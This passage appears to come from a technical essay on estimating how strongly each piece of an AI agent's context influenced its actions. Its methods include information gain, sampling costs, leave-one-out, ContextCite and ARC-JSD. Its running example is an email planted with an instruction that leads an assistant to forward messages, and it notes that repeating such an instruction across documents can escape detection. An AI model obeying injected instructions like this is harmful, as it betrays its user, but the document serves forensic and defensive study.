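Here g(a) is the gradient of log p(a | θ), and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the action distribution is to small changes in θ in each direction. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. Liu and colleagues point out that this divergence has no first-order term, so differentiating it at the actual input gives zero for every token.

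The approximation inherits the invariance of KL divergence. Doubling the scale of a coordinate doubles its entry in d and halves the derivatives with respect to it, so d′Fd does not change. Replacing the actual change d with a standard one, such as a random step of fixed length, removes this invariance because length depends on the coordinates.

The fast method in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* assumes that contexts shift the embedding equally and independently in every direction. Expected information gain is then proportional to the sum of F's diagonal entries, so it can be computed without sampling contexts. The paper acknowledges that this assumption has no theoretical motivation and relies on experiments to support it. Across 14 models, the fast score's rank correlation with susceptibility scores estimated by sampling contexts was between 0.37 and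 0.78 for open questions, but only between 0.18 and 0.47 for yes–no questions. The fast score also failed to reproduce the finding that models are less susceptible on questions about familiar entities. It seems better suited to rough screening than to replacing information gain.

Fisher Scope, from Liu and colleagues, keeps only the direction in the model's final hidden state to which the output distribution is most sensitive. They tested it by zeroing the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens and measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. The best of their three methods, including Fisher Scope, significantly outperformed the best established gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often by small margins. On a word-prediction benchmark with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average score (more negative is better) was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28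 for gradient × input and −0.26 for random tokens.

Fisher information has a similar use for model parameters. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that several methods for selecting training data use it to approximate expected information gain. The paper warns that some approximations based on the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries ignore redundancy between examples. An investigator who added up such scores for two documents containing the same instruction would also ignore the redundancy between them.

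The larger difficulty with agents is that replacing an email is too large a change for the approximation to be accurate. If the only actions are to forward or not, the log-odds of forwarding can be the single coordinate. Starting from a forwarding probability of 0.02, raising the log-odds by 0.1 gives an approximate divergence of 0.000098 nats, close to the exact 0.000101. Raising the probability to 0.75 gives an approximate divergence of 0.24 nats, about four fifths below the exact 1.27.

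### What KL divergence ignores

A measure that does not depend on the action labels cannot reflect what they mean. Suppose the probabilities of summarizing, forwarding and asking are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on average. One email makes the agent ask more often, changing them to (0.60, 0.05, 0.35), and another makes it forward more often, changing them to (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). Both emails have a realized gain of 0.63 bits, because swapping the labels "forward" and "ask" turns one case into the other. KL divergence also ignores how similar the actions are. If the probabilities are the same, a change from one colleague's address to another's scores the same as a change from a colleague's address to a stranger's.

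The targeted persuasion score of Nguyen and colleagues takes account of both through a cost that the user chooses. It is based on the Wasserstein distance W, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between answers:

score = W(distribution without the context, target) − W(distribution with the context, target)

If the target puts all its probability on one action, W is the average distance from the agent's actions to that one. If the target is forwarding and both other actions are at distance 1 from it, the score is the change in the probability of forwarding. Without an email, the probabilities of summarizing, forwarding and asking were 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69, so the instructing email scores 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74 and an ordinary one scores 0.01. But someone might argue that asking is halfway to forwarding, since the user may say yes. With asking at distance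 0.5, the instructing email scores 0.42 and the ordinary one scores −0.30. The ordinary email now appears to steer the agent away from forwarding, although it makes forwarding slightly more likely.

The cost is easier to justify when there is a natural scale. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5 models to rate 1,000 movies from 0 to 9 after reading nine positive reviews and one negative review. They used the distance between ratings as the cost and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The negative review scored as more influential in the first or last position than in the middle. The models' most likely ratings did not reveal this pattern, though a KL score might have.

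Wasserstein distance belongs to a family called integral probability metrics. Each member compares the average values of certain functions under two distributions and reports the largest difference:

distance(P, Q) = max over f of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|

The choice of functions determines the metric. Wasserstein distance uses functions whose values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the chosen distance between those outcomes. In *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, Wu, Liang and Yang (2026) use these metrics instead of KL divergence to choose experiments, arguing that KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so a tiny error in the probability of a rare event can change it greatly. If the true baseline probability of a data leak is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.001, the log-probability gain for the leak is wrong by 3.3 bits, but the difference in probability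 is wrong by only 0.0009. KL divergence has no comparable guarantee to the one Wu and colleagues prove for bounded functions, which is that the error in the score is at most proportional to the average error in the model's probabilities.

Part of their objection does not apply here, because the averaged baseline prevents infinite scores. Their experiments also show that the choice of criterion can matter less than the theory suggests. In a comparison of two product variants, expected information gain and Wasserstein distance led to the same design. In a harder problem, the two criteria gave different rankings. One design measured four informative quantities and four nearly useless ones, and the other measured eight weakly informative ones. Expected information gain was higher for the first design (11.61 against 10.00), while the Wasserstein criterion was higher for the second (1.34 against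 1.10).

Wu and colleagues also count it as an advantage that more designs score close to the best one under the Wasserstein score. In a test with 81 candidates, 11 came within 80% of the highest Wasserstein score, and only 2 came within 80% of the highest KL score. This helps an experimenter whose search is imprecise, because it is more likely to find a design almost as good as the best. Near-ties would be a drawback for an investigator trying to tell context units apart.

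*ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) values an experiment by the expected loss from the best decision available after seeing its result. It proves that every such loss corresponds to some measure of uncertainty, and vice versa. Expected information gain corresponds to a forecaster who states probabilities and whose loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurs. It therefore reflects one choice of loss among many, suited to someone who wants accurate probabilities for every action.

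In one test, a program chose five small patches of a handwritten digit to look at and then had to identify the digit. Training it for that task gave 97.4% accuracy. Choosing patches to gain information about the digit's identity gave 95.1%, and choosing them to gain information about the whole image gave 81.8%. But when the task was to locate two hidden sources, a method trained on information gain had a lower squared error than the one trained for the task, though it used about 2.5 times as much computation.

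For an agent, this approach could score a context unit by its value to a monitor that decides whether to block the next action. Suppose blocking carries a loss of 1 and an unblocked forwarding carries a loss of 10. If the monitor doesn't read the email, the expected loss from letting the agent proceed is 0.093 × 10 = 0.93, so it does not block. If it reads the email first, it blocks only after instructing emails, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Reading the email is therefore worth 0.65, while reading the user's line about checking is worth nothing because that line does not affect forwarding. If an unblocked forwarding carried a loss of 100, the monitor would block every action whether or not it read the email, so reading it would be worth nothing, even though the email would still have the same influence on the agent.

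## Estimating information gain and what it costs

The examples so far used known action probabilities. With a real agent, the investigator has to get them from the model, and the method depends on whether the provider returns token probabilities or only text.

Commercial providers do not always return probabilities for the models that run agents. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get them with reasoning turned off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed JSON structure. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. These posts concern models older than the current ones, so an investigator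 would need to check each current model. Probabilities are easier to get from open models. *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains that vLLM, a program for running these models, has a setting that returns the probability of every token in a given text without generating anything new. The investigator can append a possible action to the prompt and read off its probability.

### Exact scoring of a short list of actions

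With token probabilities and a short list of actions, no sampling is necessary:

1. Write each action as the text the model would produce, up to the point where it differs from all the others.
2. Put each content from the replacement distribution into the context, and multiply token probabilities to get the probability of each action.
3. Assign any remaining probability to a category called "anything else".
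4. Average each action's probability over the contents, weighted by how likely each content is. This gives the baseline p(a).
5. For the actual content, add up p(a | x) log₂ [p(a | x) / p(a)] over the actions. This is the realized gain.
6. Do the same for every other content and take the weighted average. This is the expected gain.

The last step needs no further model calls, because the baseline already required the probabilities under every content. If "anything else" has a large share of the probability, the list of actions is missing something and the score is probably too low, since merging actions never increases the gain.

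Agents that reason before acting complicate the second step. The probability of an action is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(reasoning | x) p(a | x, reasoning)

The investigator can sample several pieces of reasoning for each content, score the list of actions after each one, and average the results. This is more precise than also sampling the action, but the improvement is small if the reasoning nearly always determines the action.

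### Sampling long actions

An email or a block of code has too many possible versions to list. The investigator can sample some instead:

1. Sample M actions with the actual content in place.
2. Score each sampled action under every other content.
3. Average its probabilities over the contents to get p(a).
4. Average log₂ [p(a | x) / p(a)] over the M actions.

A 200-token action may have a probability too small for a computer to store, so software should add the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities, and rescale the sums before the averaging in step 3.

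The estimate is correct on average but noisy. For the instructing email, the log ratio is 3.01 bits if the agent forwards the message and −2.05 bits if it summarizes. The standard deviation is 2.1 bits, so an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.21 bits, compared with a true gain of 1.82 bits. Estimates can also be negative, although the gain itself cannot. An ordinary email has a gain of 0.065 bits, but if the agent forwards the message in one of ten samples, the estimate is about −0.12 bits. The agent will forward the message in at least one of ten samples about 18% of the time.

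Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise with a technique called Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is known. The model's token choices are random, but the probabilities of all the tokens it could have chosen are available at each position. Their estimator therefore uses the sampled action only to decide which positions to visit. At each one it computes the full KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

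estimate = (1/M) Σ Σ D(p(next token | x, tokens so far) ‖ p(next token | tokens so far))

The sums run over every position in every sample. No term is negative, so the estimate is never negative. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is correct on average and never has a higher variance than the simple estimator. It needs no extra model calls but requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, not just the few most likely.

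The method was tested on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive movie reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The estimated divergence was 6.76. The method reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. This roughly halves the variance, so about half as many samples give the same precision. A correction that many reinforcement-learning libraries use did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54 for one sample per prompt. It adds the term p(a) / p(a | x) − 1, which averages zero but can be very large for an action that is far more likely under the baseline.

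Amini and colleagues compared two models, whereas attribution compares one context with an average over several. Their estimator still works, but the weights in the average change as the agent generates the action. Each content's weight is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the probability of the tokens so far given that content. For example, once the email assistant has begun a call to the forwarding tool, the weight of emails containing instructions rises from 10% to 81%.

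When an agent reasons before acting, the simplest approach is to treat the reasoning and the action as one long action. This gives an upper limit on the information gain for the action alone, because a unit of context can change the reasoning without changing what the agent does.

### Counting samples

If the provider returns only text, the investigator can sample n actions under each content, sort them into categories, and use the frequencies as probabilities in the exact calculation. The scores will be too high. Even when a unit has no influence, the frequencies differ by chance, and KL divergence counts every difference as positive. With C categories and K equally likely contents, the average excess is approximately

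(C − 1)(K − 1) / (2nK) nats

With 3 categories and 11 contents sampled 100 times each, this is only 0.013 bits. With 20 categories it is 0.12 bits, half the expected gain of the email channel. The formula assumes that every category occurs several times under each content, so it is unreliable for categories that almost never occur.

An expected gain can be corrected by subtracting the formula's value, or by repeatedly shuffling the sampled actions at random among the contents, recomputing the score each time, and subtracting the average of those scores. Shuffling also works with unequal numbers of samples. Either correction can leave a slightly negative score, which means that the samples show no influence.

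Counting works badly for rare actions, whichever score is used. If an agent leaks data once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 samples will contain no leak. Estimating the leak's probability to within roughly 10% takes about 100,000 samples. With token probabilities, scoring the leak as one of the listed actions takes one call.

### Why expected gain is harder to estimate

Expected gain averages log₂ p(a | x) − log₂ p(a) over contents and actions. Because the baseline p(a) is itself an average over contents, the second term is the logarithm of an average. If the replacements are a fixed list, the investigator can compute that average exactly. But if a language model writes them, there is no end to the possible contents and the average is itself an estimate. Nested Monte Carlo handles this with one loop inside another:

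1. Draw a content and sample an action under it.
2. Draw M new contents and average the action's probability over them.
3. Record the difference between the two logarithms.
4. Repeat N times and average.

The inner average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose each inner loop draws ten emails, and each email has a one in ten chance of containing the instruction. In 35% of loops, none of the ten contains it, and the estimated probability of forwarding is 0.02 instead of 0.093. These loops lower the average logarithm more than loops with two or three such emails raise it. The logarithm averages −3.94 instead of −3.43, which raises the average estimate of expected gain from 0.24 bits to 0.29.

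Huan and colleagues report that the bias is positive and falls in proportion to 1/M, while the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Reaching an error of size e therefore requires N of order e⁻² and M of order e⁻¹, or on the order of e⁻³ scorings in total. Halving the error takes eight times as many scorings, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) reduces the computation required to order e⁻². The method starts with a rough estimate from a small inner loop and adds one correction for each doubling of the loop. To compute a correction, it splits the contents sampled in the inner loop into two halves and compares the logarithm of the overall average with the mean of the logarithms of the two halves' averages. Most of the random error cancels because the mean of the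 two halves' averages is exactly the overall average. The corrections soon become small, so those with the longest loops need only a few repetitions.

The proof requires that the ratio p(a | x) / p(a) and its logarithm are rarely extreme. Formally, the average of the ratio to the power r and the average of its absolute logarithm to the power s must both be finite for some r, s > 2 with (r − 2)(s − 2) ≥ 4. A finite list of replacements always meets this condition because the ratio cannot exceed 1/p(x). The condition can fail when the supply of replacements is unlimited, for example if every possible email contains a different reference number and the agent copies it into its action.

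Newer methods are even faster. *Median Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo for Nested Integration* (Bartuska, Liu and Tempone, 2026) cites one whose computational work is almost e⁻⁸ᐟ⁹. These methods are hard to apply to a collection of emails because they spread their sample points evenly and rely on the result changing smoothly between them.

Investigators can avoid nesting for most logs. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that nesting is unnecessary when there are finitely many outcomes, which for an agent means a short list of actions. The investigator draws N contents, scores every action under each, and uses the same scores for both terms. This takes N scorings instead of N × M, and the computation required is of order e⁻². If the actions are long but the replacements form a short list, the investigator can compute the inner average as an exact sum and sample only the actions.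 If both lists are short, exact scoring is enough. Nested Monte Carlo is needed only when both the actions and the replacements are open-ended.

Reusing the same contents reverses the bias. With ten random emails, the estimate for the email channel averages 0.20 bits, because samples without an instructing email give a gain of zero. Using fresh contents for the inner loop gave 0.29 bits. The true value should lie between the averages of the two estimates, so an investigator can compute both and add contents until they are close.

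### What a small sample cannot show

With K equally likely replacements, the expected gain of a unit cannot exceed log₂ K bits, or 3.32 bits for ten replacements, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the unit's content. Suppose an agent copies an account number from an invoice into a payment. If there are 1,000 equally likely account numbers, the true gain is nearly 10 bits, but an estimate from ten invoices would be only 3.32 bits. A second document that determined only which of ten folders the agent opened would get the same score. If several units tie at the limit, the investigator probably needs more replacements before ranking them.

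McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats if it must hold with 99% confidence for every distribution. For lower bounds on KL divergence, the limit is ln N, even if we know the first distribution exactly and sample only the second.

Suppose 100 samples from the baseline contain no data leak. The baseline could still behave exactly like the actual context 1% of the time, since 100 samples would include no such case more than a third of the time. The divergence would then be at most ln 100 nats, or 6.6 bits, so we can't confidently claim more than that from these samples. Token probabilities remove this problem if the replacements are a fixed list, but not if the list is a sample from a larger population, because one unseen email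 in a hundred might have the same effect as the actual one.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. This can produce realistic values when the mutual information is large, but the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound. For attribution, log K is usually a tighter limit than 2 ln N + 5. With 100 samples, 2 ln N + 5 is about 20 bits, far more than ten replacements could show.

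### A budget for 40 units

Suppose a log contains 40 units and the investigator writes 10 replacements for each. Including the original, that makes 401 contexts. If the next token is enough to tell the actions apart, exact scoring takes one model call per context, or 401 calls. Drawing 100 samples per context takes 40,100 calls.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The cost figures assume a context of 50,000 tokens and 200 tokens per sampled action. For exact scoring, they also assume a model that has the same prices and returns token probabilities.

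| | Exact scoring | 100 samples per context |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 401 | 40,100 |
| List price | $160 | $16,400 |
| With cached prefixes | $83 | $820 |
| With cached prefixes and batch discount | $41 | $410 |

Most of the saving comes from caching. A model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt do not depend on what follows, so a server can store and reuse them. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it. Samples from the same context can share nearly all of their input, so each one after the first costs $0.01 for input instead of $0.40. If the samples are sent too far apart, the stored text may expire.

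Changed contexts can reuse less stored computation. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* says the program identifies each stored block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. Replacing a unit therefore makes the stored blocks after it unusable, even where the text is identical. Replacing a line in the system prompt means processing almost the entire context again, whereas replacing the latest tool output requires very little reprocessing. The table assumes that, on average, half of the context comes before the changed unit.

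The price of cached input can matter more than the price of uncached input. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, only 25% more than the price for Fable 5.2, but its cached price of $1 was five times Fable 5.2's. With caching, the same 40,100 samples would cost about $2,500 on GPT-6 Astra, compared with $820 on Fable 5.2. Reasoning can also cost more than everything else combined. If Fable 5.2 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each action, its cached total would rise to about $2,400. These figures cover only the next action. Re-running the agent for another ten steps would multiply the number of calls by at least ten.

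### Reducing the number of samples

Screening reduces the number of calls by ruling out units that clearly have little influence. For example, the investigator could try two replacements for each unit, with 20 samples per replacement, and then score only the top ten units in full. Including 100 samples of the unchanged context, this takes 11,700 calls instead of 40,100.

This screening is reasonable for realized gain, since the actual content is always part of the comparison. It is riskier for expected gain. If one email in ten contains an instruction, two random replacements will both be ordinary 81% of the time, so if the actual email is also ordinary, the screening will probably discard the email channel. When two documents contain the same instruction, screening units one at a time can also discard both documents.

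It also helps to draw more samples from the unchanged context than from each changed one. Every comparison uses the unchanged context, so an unlucky set of samples from it distorts all 40 scores. Raising its sample count from 100 to 1,000 costs about $16 at the cached prices.

Shared random numbers make small differences easier to detect. Suppose the probability of forwarding is 0.10 with the actual content and 0.12 with a replacement. With 100 independent samples of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.044, more than twice the difference. If the software uses the same random number to choose the action in both contexts, the two choices differ only 2% of the time, and the standard error falls to 0.014. Independent sampling would need about ten times as many samples to match this precision.

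*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) tested the idea on comparisons between models and reached the same conclusions on benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples. The reduction could be smaller for an agent's actions, since two long outputs have little in common once their wording has diverged. The investigator also needs control of the sampling software, which is easier to get with an open model.

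A proxy model can reduce the cost further. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the full set of cached samples would cost about $25. An open model can also supply token probabilities that are unavailable from a commercial one. But the scores then describe the proxy's behavior, and a weaker model might follow an injected instruction that the actual agent would ignore, or fail to understand one that the agent would follow. Before relying on a proxy, the investigator should sample both models on a few contexts, including some from units that the proxy ranked low. Using the proxy only for screening limits the effect of these differences, although any unit it wrongly discards will not be tested again.

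### Finding the noise floor

Comparing the unchanged context with itself shows how large a score can be by chance. The simplest version draws two sets of samples using that context and computes the information gain between them as if one set came from a replacement context. The true gain is zero, so any nonzero score is noise.

For a usable threshold, the comparison should imitate the full calculation:

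1. Draw 1,100 samples from the unchanged context.
2. Divide them randomly into 11 sets of 100. Treat one set as the actual content and the other ten as replacements.
3. Compute the realized gain, using the same categories as in the real analysis.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times and record the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

With three categories, this value should be about 0.04 bits. It is the noise floor for a single unit, but among 40 irrelevant units some may exceed it by chance. A cautious threshold for the highest of 40 scores is about 0.09 bits. The ordinary email's gain of 0.065 bits is above the noise floor but below this threshold, so 100 samples per context would not reliably distinguish it from zero. Using finer categories raises the noise floor. Any bias correction should also be applied to these comparisons, so that the threshold and the scores are on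 the same scale.

Exact scoring has a much lower noise floor, but it isn't always zero because some servers return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. Scoring the unchanged context several times will reveal this variation.

### Attaching an interval to a ranking

The estimated gains of two units can both be well above the noise floor and still rank the units in the wrong order. Suppose the estimates are 1.82 and 1.50 bits, with independent standard errors of 0.21 and 0.20. The difference is 0.32 bits with a standard error of 0.29, so if the true gains equaled these estimates, repeating the analysis would reverse the order about one time in seven.

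With 40 units, the bootstrap is easier than comparing every pair. It imitates repeating the analysis by drawing new samples from the existing ones:

1. For each context, draw as many actions as before from the recorded samples, allowing repeats. Use the same redrawn set for the unchanged context in every comparison.
2. For each unit, redraw the replacements in the same way.
3. Recompute all the scores, correct their bias and rank the units.
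4. Repeat 1,000 times.

The investigator can then report the range of ranks each unit held in 95% of the repetitions and how often it ranked first. A unit with a range of 1 to 2 is a strong candidate, while one with a range of 3 to 25 has no meaningful rank.

Redrawing the replacements matters even with exact scoring, because the choice of replacements can affect a score more than action sampling does. Suppose the investigator draws ten replacements for the instructing email at random from old logs and gives all 11 contents equal weight. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten contains an instruction, which makes the email's realized gain 1.89 bits, and a 19% chance that two do, which makes it 0.94 bits. Taking more samples per context would not reduce this difference.

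The bootstrap only resamples the existing replacements, so it cannot be used to detect that a kind of content is missing from them. If the logs show how common each kind is, the investigator can include every kind and weight it by its frequency. In this example, one instructing email with a weight of 0.1 and one ordinary email with a weight of 0.9 would give the exact gain of 1.82 bits. Real emails of the same kind differ, so the investigator would still need several examples of each.

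## How ablation and gradient attribution work, compared with information gain

In the budget above, scoring 40 units against ten replacements each took 401 contexts. Ablation and gradient methods usually need less compute. Leave-one-out needs 41 contexts for the same log, and some gradient methods score every token with one forward pass (which computes the output) and one backward pass (which computes the derivatives). Much of the saving comes from measuring something narrower than information gain.

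### Leave-one-out

1. Compute the log-probability of the recorded action with the full context.
2. Delete one unit and compute the log-probability of the same action again.
3. Subtract the second number from the first to get the unit's score.
4. Put the unit back and repeat with the next one.

If the email assistant forwarded the message, deleting the instructing email lowers the probability of forwarding from 0.75 to 0.01, so the email's ablation score is log₂ 75 = 6.23 bits. Its log-probability gain over the replacement average was 3.01 bits. The ablation score is higher because the agent forwards less often with no email than it does on average with a replacement email.

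If the agent had asked the user instead, the same email would score −3.79 bits, because asking is much more likely without the email. As with log-probability gain, averaging these scores over the agent's action probabilities gives a realized gain, which here is the 4.37 bits found earlier with deletion as the baseline. An investigator can therefore keep using deletion but score all the actions, or keep scoring a single action but use realistic replacements.

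Researchers also rescale the scores in different ways. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of long agent runs, divides each score by the number of tokens in the target. If an email affects only the address in a 200-token tool call, a drop of 6 bits becomes 0.03 bits per token. This doesn't change the ranking of units for that call, but scores for long and short actions can no longer be compared as total effects.

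Trinh and colleagues adapted leave-one-out to separate context from prior knowledge. They set negative scores to zero, expressed the others as shares of the total, and counted a passage as supporting the answer if its share was at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. A share doesn't show how large an effect is, since a passage that scores 0.001 bits has a share of 100% if all the others score zero. Setting negative scores to zero would also erase the effect of a security notice that made forwarding less likely.

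Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made leave-one-out practical for long contexts. They wanted to approximate the scores of 70-billion-parameter models, and combined several shortcuts:

- Caching the results for the text before the deleted unit saves about half the computation in theory. In practice, it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast.
- A smaller model from the same family can score the large model's response. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.
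- The small model can also be used only to discard units, leaving the large model to score the rest. Keeping the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten retained 85% of the units with outlying scores under the large model.
- Whole paragraphs can be scored first, and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs.

Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response.

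Scoring paragraphs first works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97, but this step, like other kinds of screening, could still discard repeated instructions. Most of the AttriBoT tests measured agreement with exact leave-one-out, so they could not reveal mistakes that exact leave-one-out also makes.

### ContextCite

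ContextCite, also from 2024, deletes many units at once and works out their separate effects statistically:

1. Draw random masks, each of which keeps or deletes every unit with equal probability.
2. For each mask, compute the probability f of the original response given the remaining units.
3. Convert f to log-odds, log[f / (1 − f)].
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which units are present. Use its weights as the scores.

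The fit minimizes

Σ (log-odds − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here vᵢ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is not, wᵢ is the unit's weight, b is a constant, and the first sum runs over the masks. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. Without it, the weights would not be uniquely determined when there are more units than masks. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a language model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 masks were enough to estimate the weights. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

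Log-odds suit a linear model because they have no upper or lower limit, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a long response, the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability, because the exact wording has a tiny probability f and 1 − f is almost 1. For a short action that the agent was almost certain to take, the two differ greatly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and two question-answering datasets by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the response's log-probability fell. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size and a measure of semantic similarity. A method can outperform leave-one-out only when several sentences are removed together, because leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing each sentence alone.

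The ContextCite paper also tested malicious instructions planted in the context, some handwritten and some produced by an optimization program. The method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This suggests it might also work on the forwarded email, although the tests traced written answers rather than tool calls.

An attacker who repeats an instruction would be harder to catch. In the earlier example, forwarding had a probability of 0.75 if at least one of two documents contained the instruction and 0.02 otherwise, a difference of 7.2 bits in log-odds. Fitting the linear model to every possible mask, without the penalty, gives each document 3.6 bits, half the difference, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero. With ten such documents, one document makes a difference only when a mask deletes the other nine. The same fit then gives each document about 0.014 bits, and 32 random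 masks would probably never delete all ten.

### Learning from attention and removing tools

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. Some heads concentrate on text relevant to the response and others on text that seems unrelated, so averaging them all is unreliable. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to rely on each head. In their method, AT2, a unit's score is

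Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives the unit while the model writes the response)

AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ by training on random ablations, then reuses them for every later response from that model. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. After roughly 2,000 attributions, AT2 has used less total compute than ContextCite with 32 masks, so it suits routine monitoring better than investigating a single incident.

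AT2 performed about as well as using many ablations to fit a separate linear model to each example, and consistently better than gradients and average attention. It also worked when the training examples came from a general collection instead of the task at hand. However, its scores have no fixed scale, because training rewards correlation with the measured effects, and doubling all the coefficients leaves that correlation unchanged. An AT2 score can help rank units for one action, but it is not in bits, so it cannot be compared with a noise floor measured in bits.

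*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores tools instead of text. It reruns the agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each new response to the one the agent wrote with all of them, using the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. Each tool's score is its Shapley value for this similarity. The method doesn't require token probabilities or access to the model's weights.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the scores were fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.945 across three repetitions on nine prompts. When the program added four irrelevant tools to three useful ones, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and ranked first on six of seven prompts, while the irrelevant tools averaged 0.07. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. This last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scores are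 calculated partly from the effect of removing each tool.

For the forwarded message, AgentSHAP would measure the importance of the email-reading tool rather than the effect of an instruction in the email. The tool would probably score highly whether or not the email contained an instruction, because the agent cannot summarize messages it cannot read. Embedding similarity could also miss a change of recipient. The number of runs is another problem. Eight tools took about 130 runs, because the program tests roughly half of all possible subsets. Testing the same fraction with 20 tools would take more than 500,000 runs, although the program can sample a smaller fraction.

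### From one response to a distribution

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and AT2 all measure changes in the probability of one recorded response, and AgentSHAP measures changes in similarity to one response. ARC-JSD comes closer to information gain because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, including those the model did not choose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, describe the procedure:

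1. Record the model's response with the full context.
2. Delete one sentence of the context.
3. At each position in the recorded response, compare the next-token distributions with and without the sentence.
4. Add up the differences over all positions.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m)

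This is the expected information gain of a unit that is equally likely to have its actual content or to be missing, so it is always from 0 to 1 bit. For the instructing email and the three possible actions, it is 0.59 bits.

Li and colleagues used 440 questions from TyDi QA and 1,000 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The contexts averaged about 5 sentences in TyDi QA, 51 in HotpotQA and 94 in MuSiQue. They counted a method as correct when its highest-scoring sentence matched the one annotators had marked as containing the answer. In discussing the MuSiQue results, they report an average improvement of about 10.7% over earlier methods, including ContextCite.

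These annotations mark the sentence that supports the answer, which may not be the one that influenced the model. The compute comparison wrongly squares the number of ContextCite masks, so 256 masks appear to take about 7.5 times as much compute as ARC-JSD on MuSiQue. Multiplying the number of masks by the context length instead gives a factor of about 2.7, or less if deleting sentences shortens the input.

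Li and colleagues also replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with other measures on MuSiQue and found that it gave the best combination of accuracy and cost. They suggest several reasons:

- KL divergence becomes extremely large when a token that was likely with the sentence is almost impossible without it.
- Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, treats a 5% change among unlikely tokens the same as a 5% drop in the most likely one.
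- Wasserstein distance needs a distance between every pair of tokens, and there is no natural one for a vocabulary of 152,000.

The objection to KL divergence applies to deletion but not to an averaged baseline, such as the replacement average or m.

ARC-JSD can also report that no passage was used. Li and colleagues prefer this to naming the highest-scoring sentence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the median noise. Attribution in an agent's log needs the same option, but the threshold is hard to transfer because the score is a sum over tokens. Noise that stays below 0.02 bits in a ten-token answer could exceed it in a 200-token tool call.

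### Why the sum is not the full divergence

When Li and colleagues switched off ten important attention heads, ARC-JSD's total averaged 2.23. The divergence between the distributions over whole responses cannot exceed 1 bit, so the total is a different quantity.

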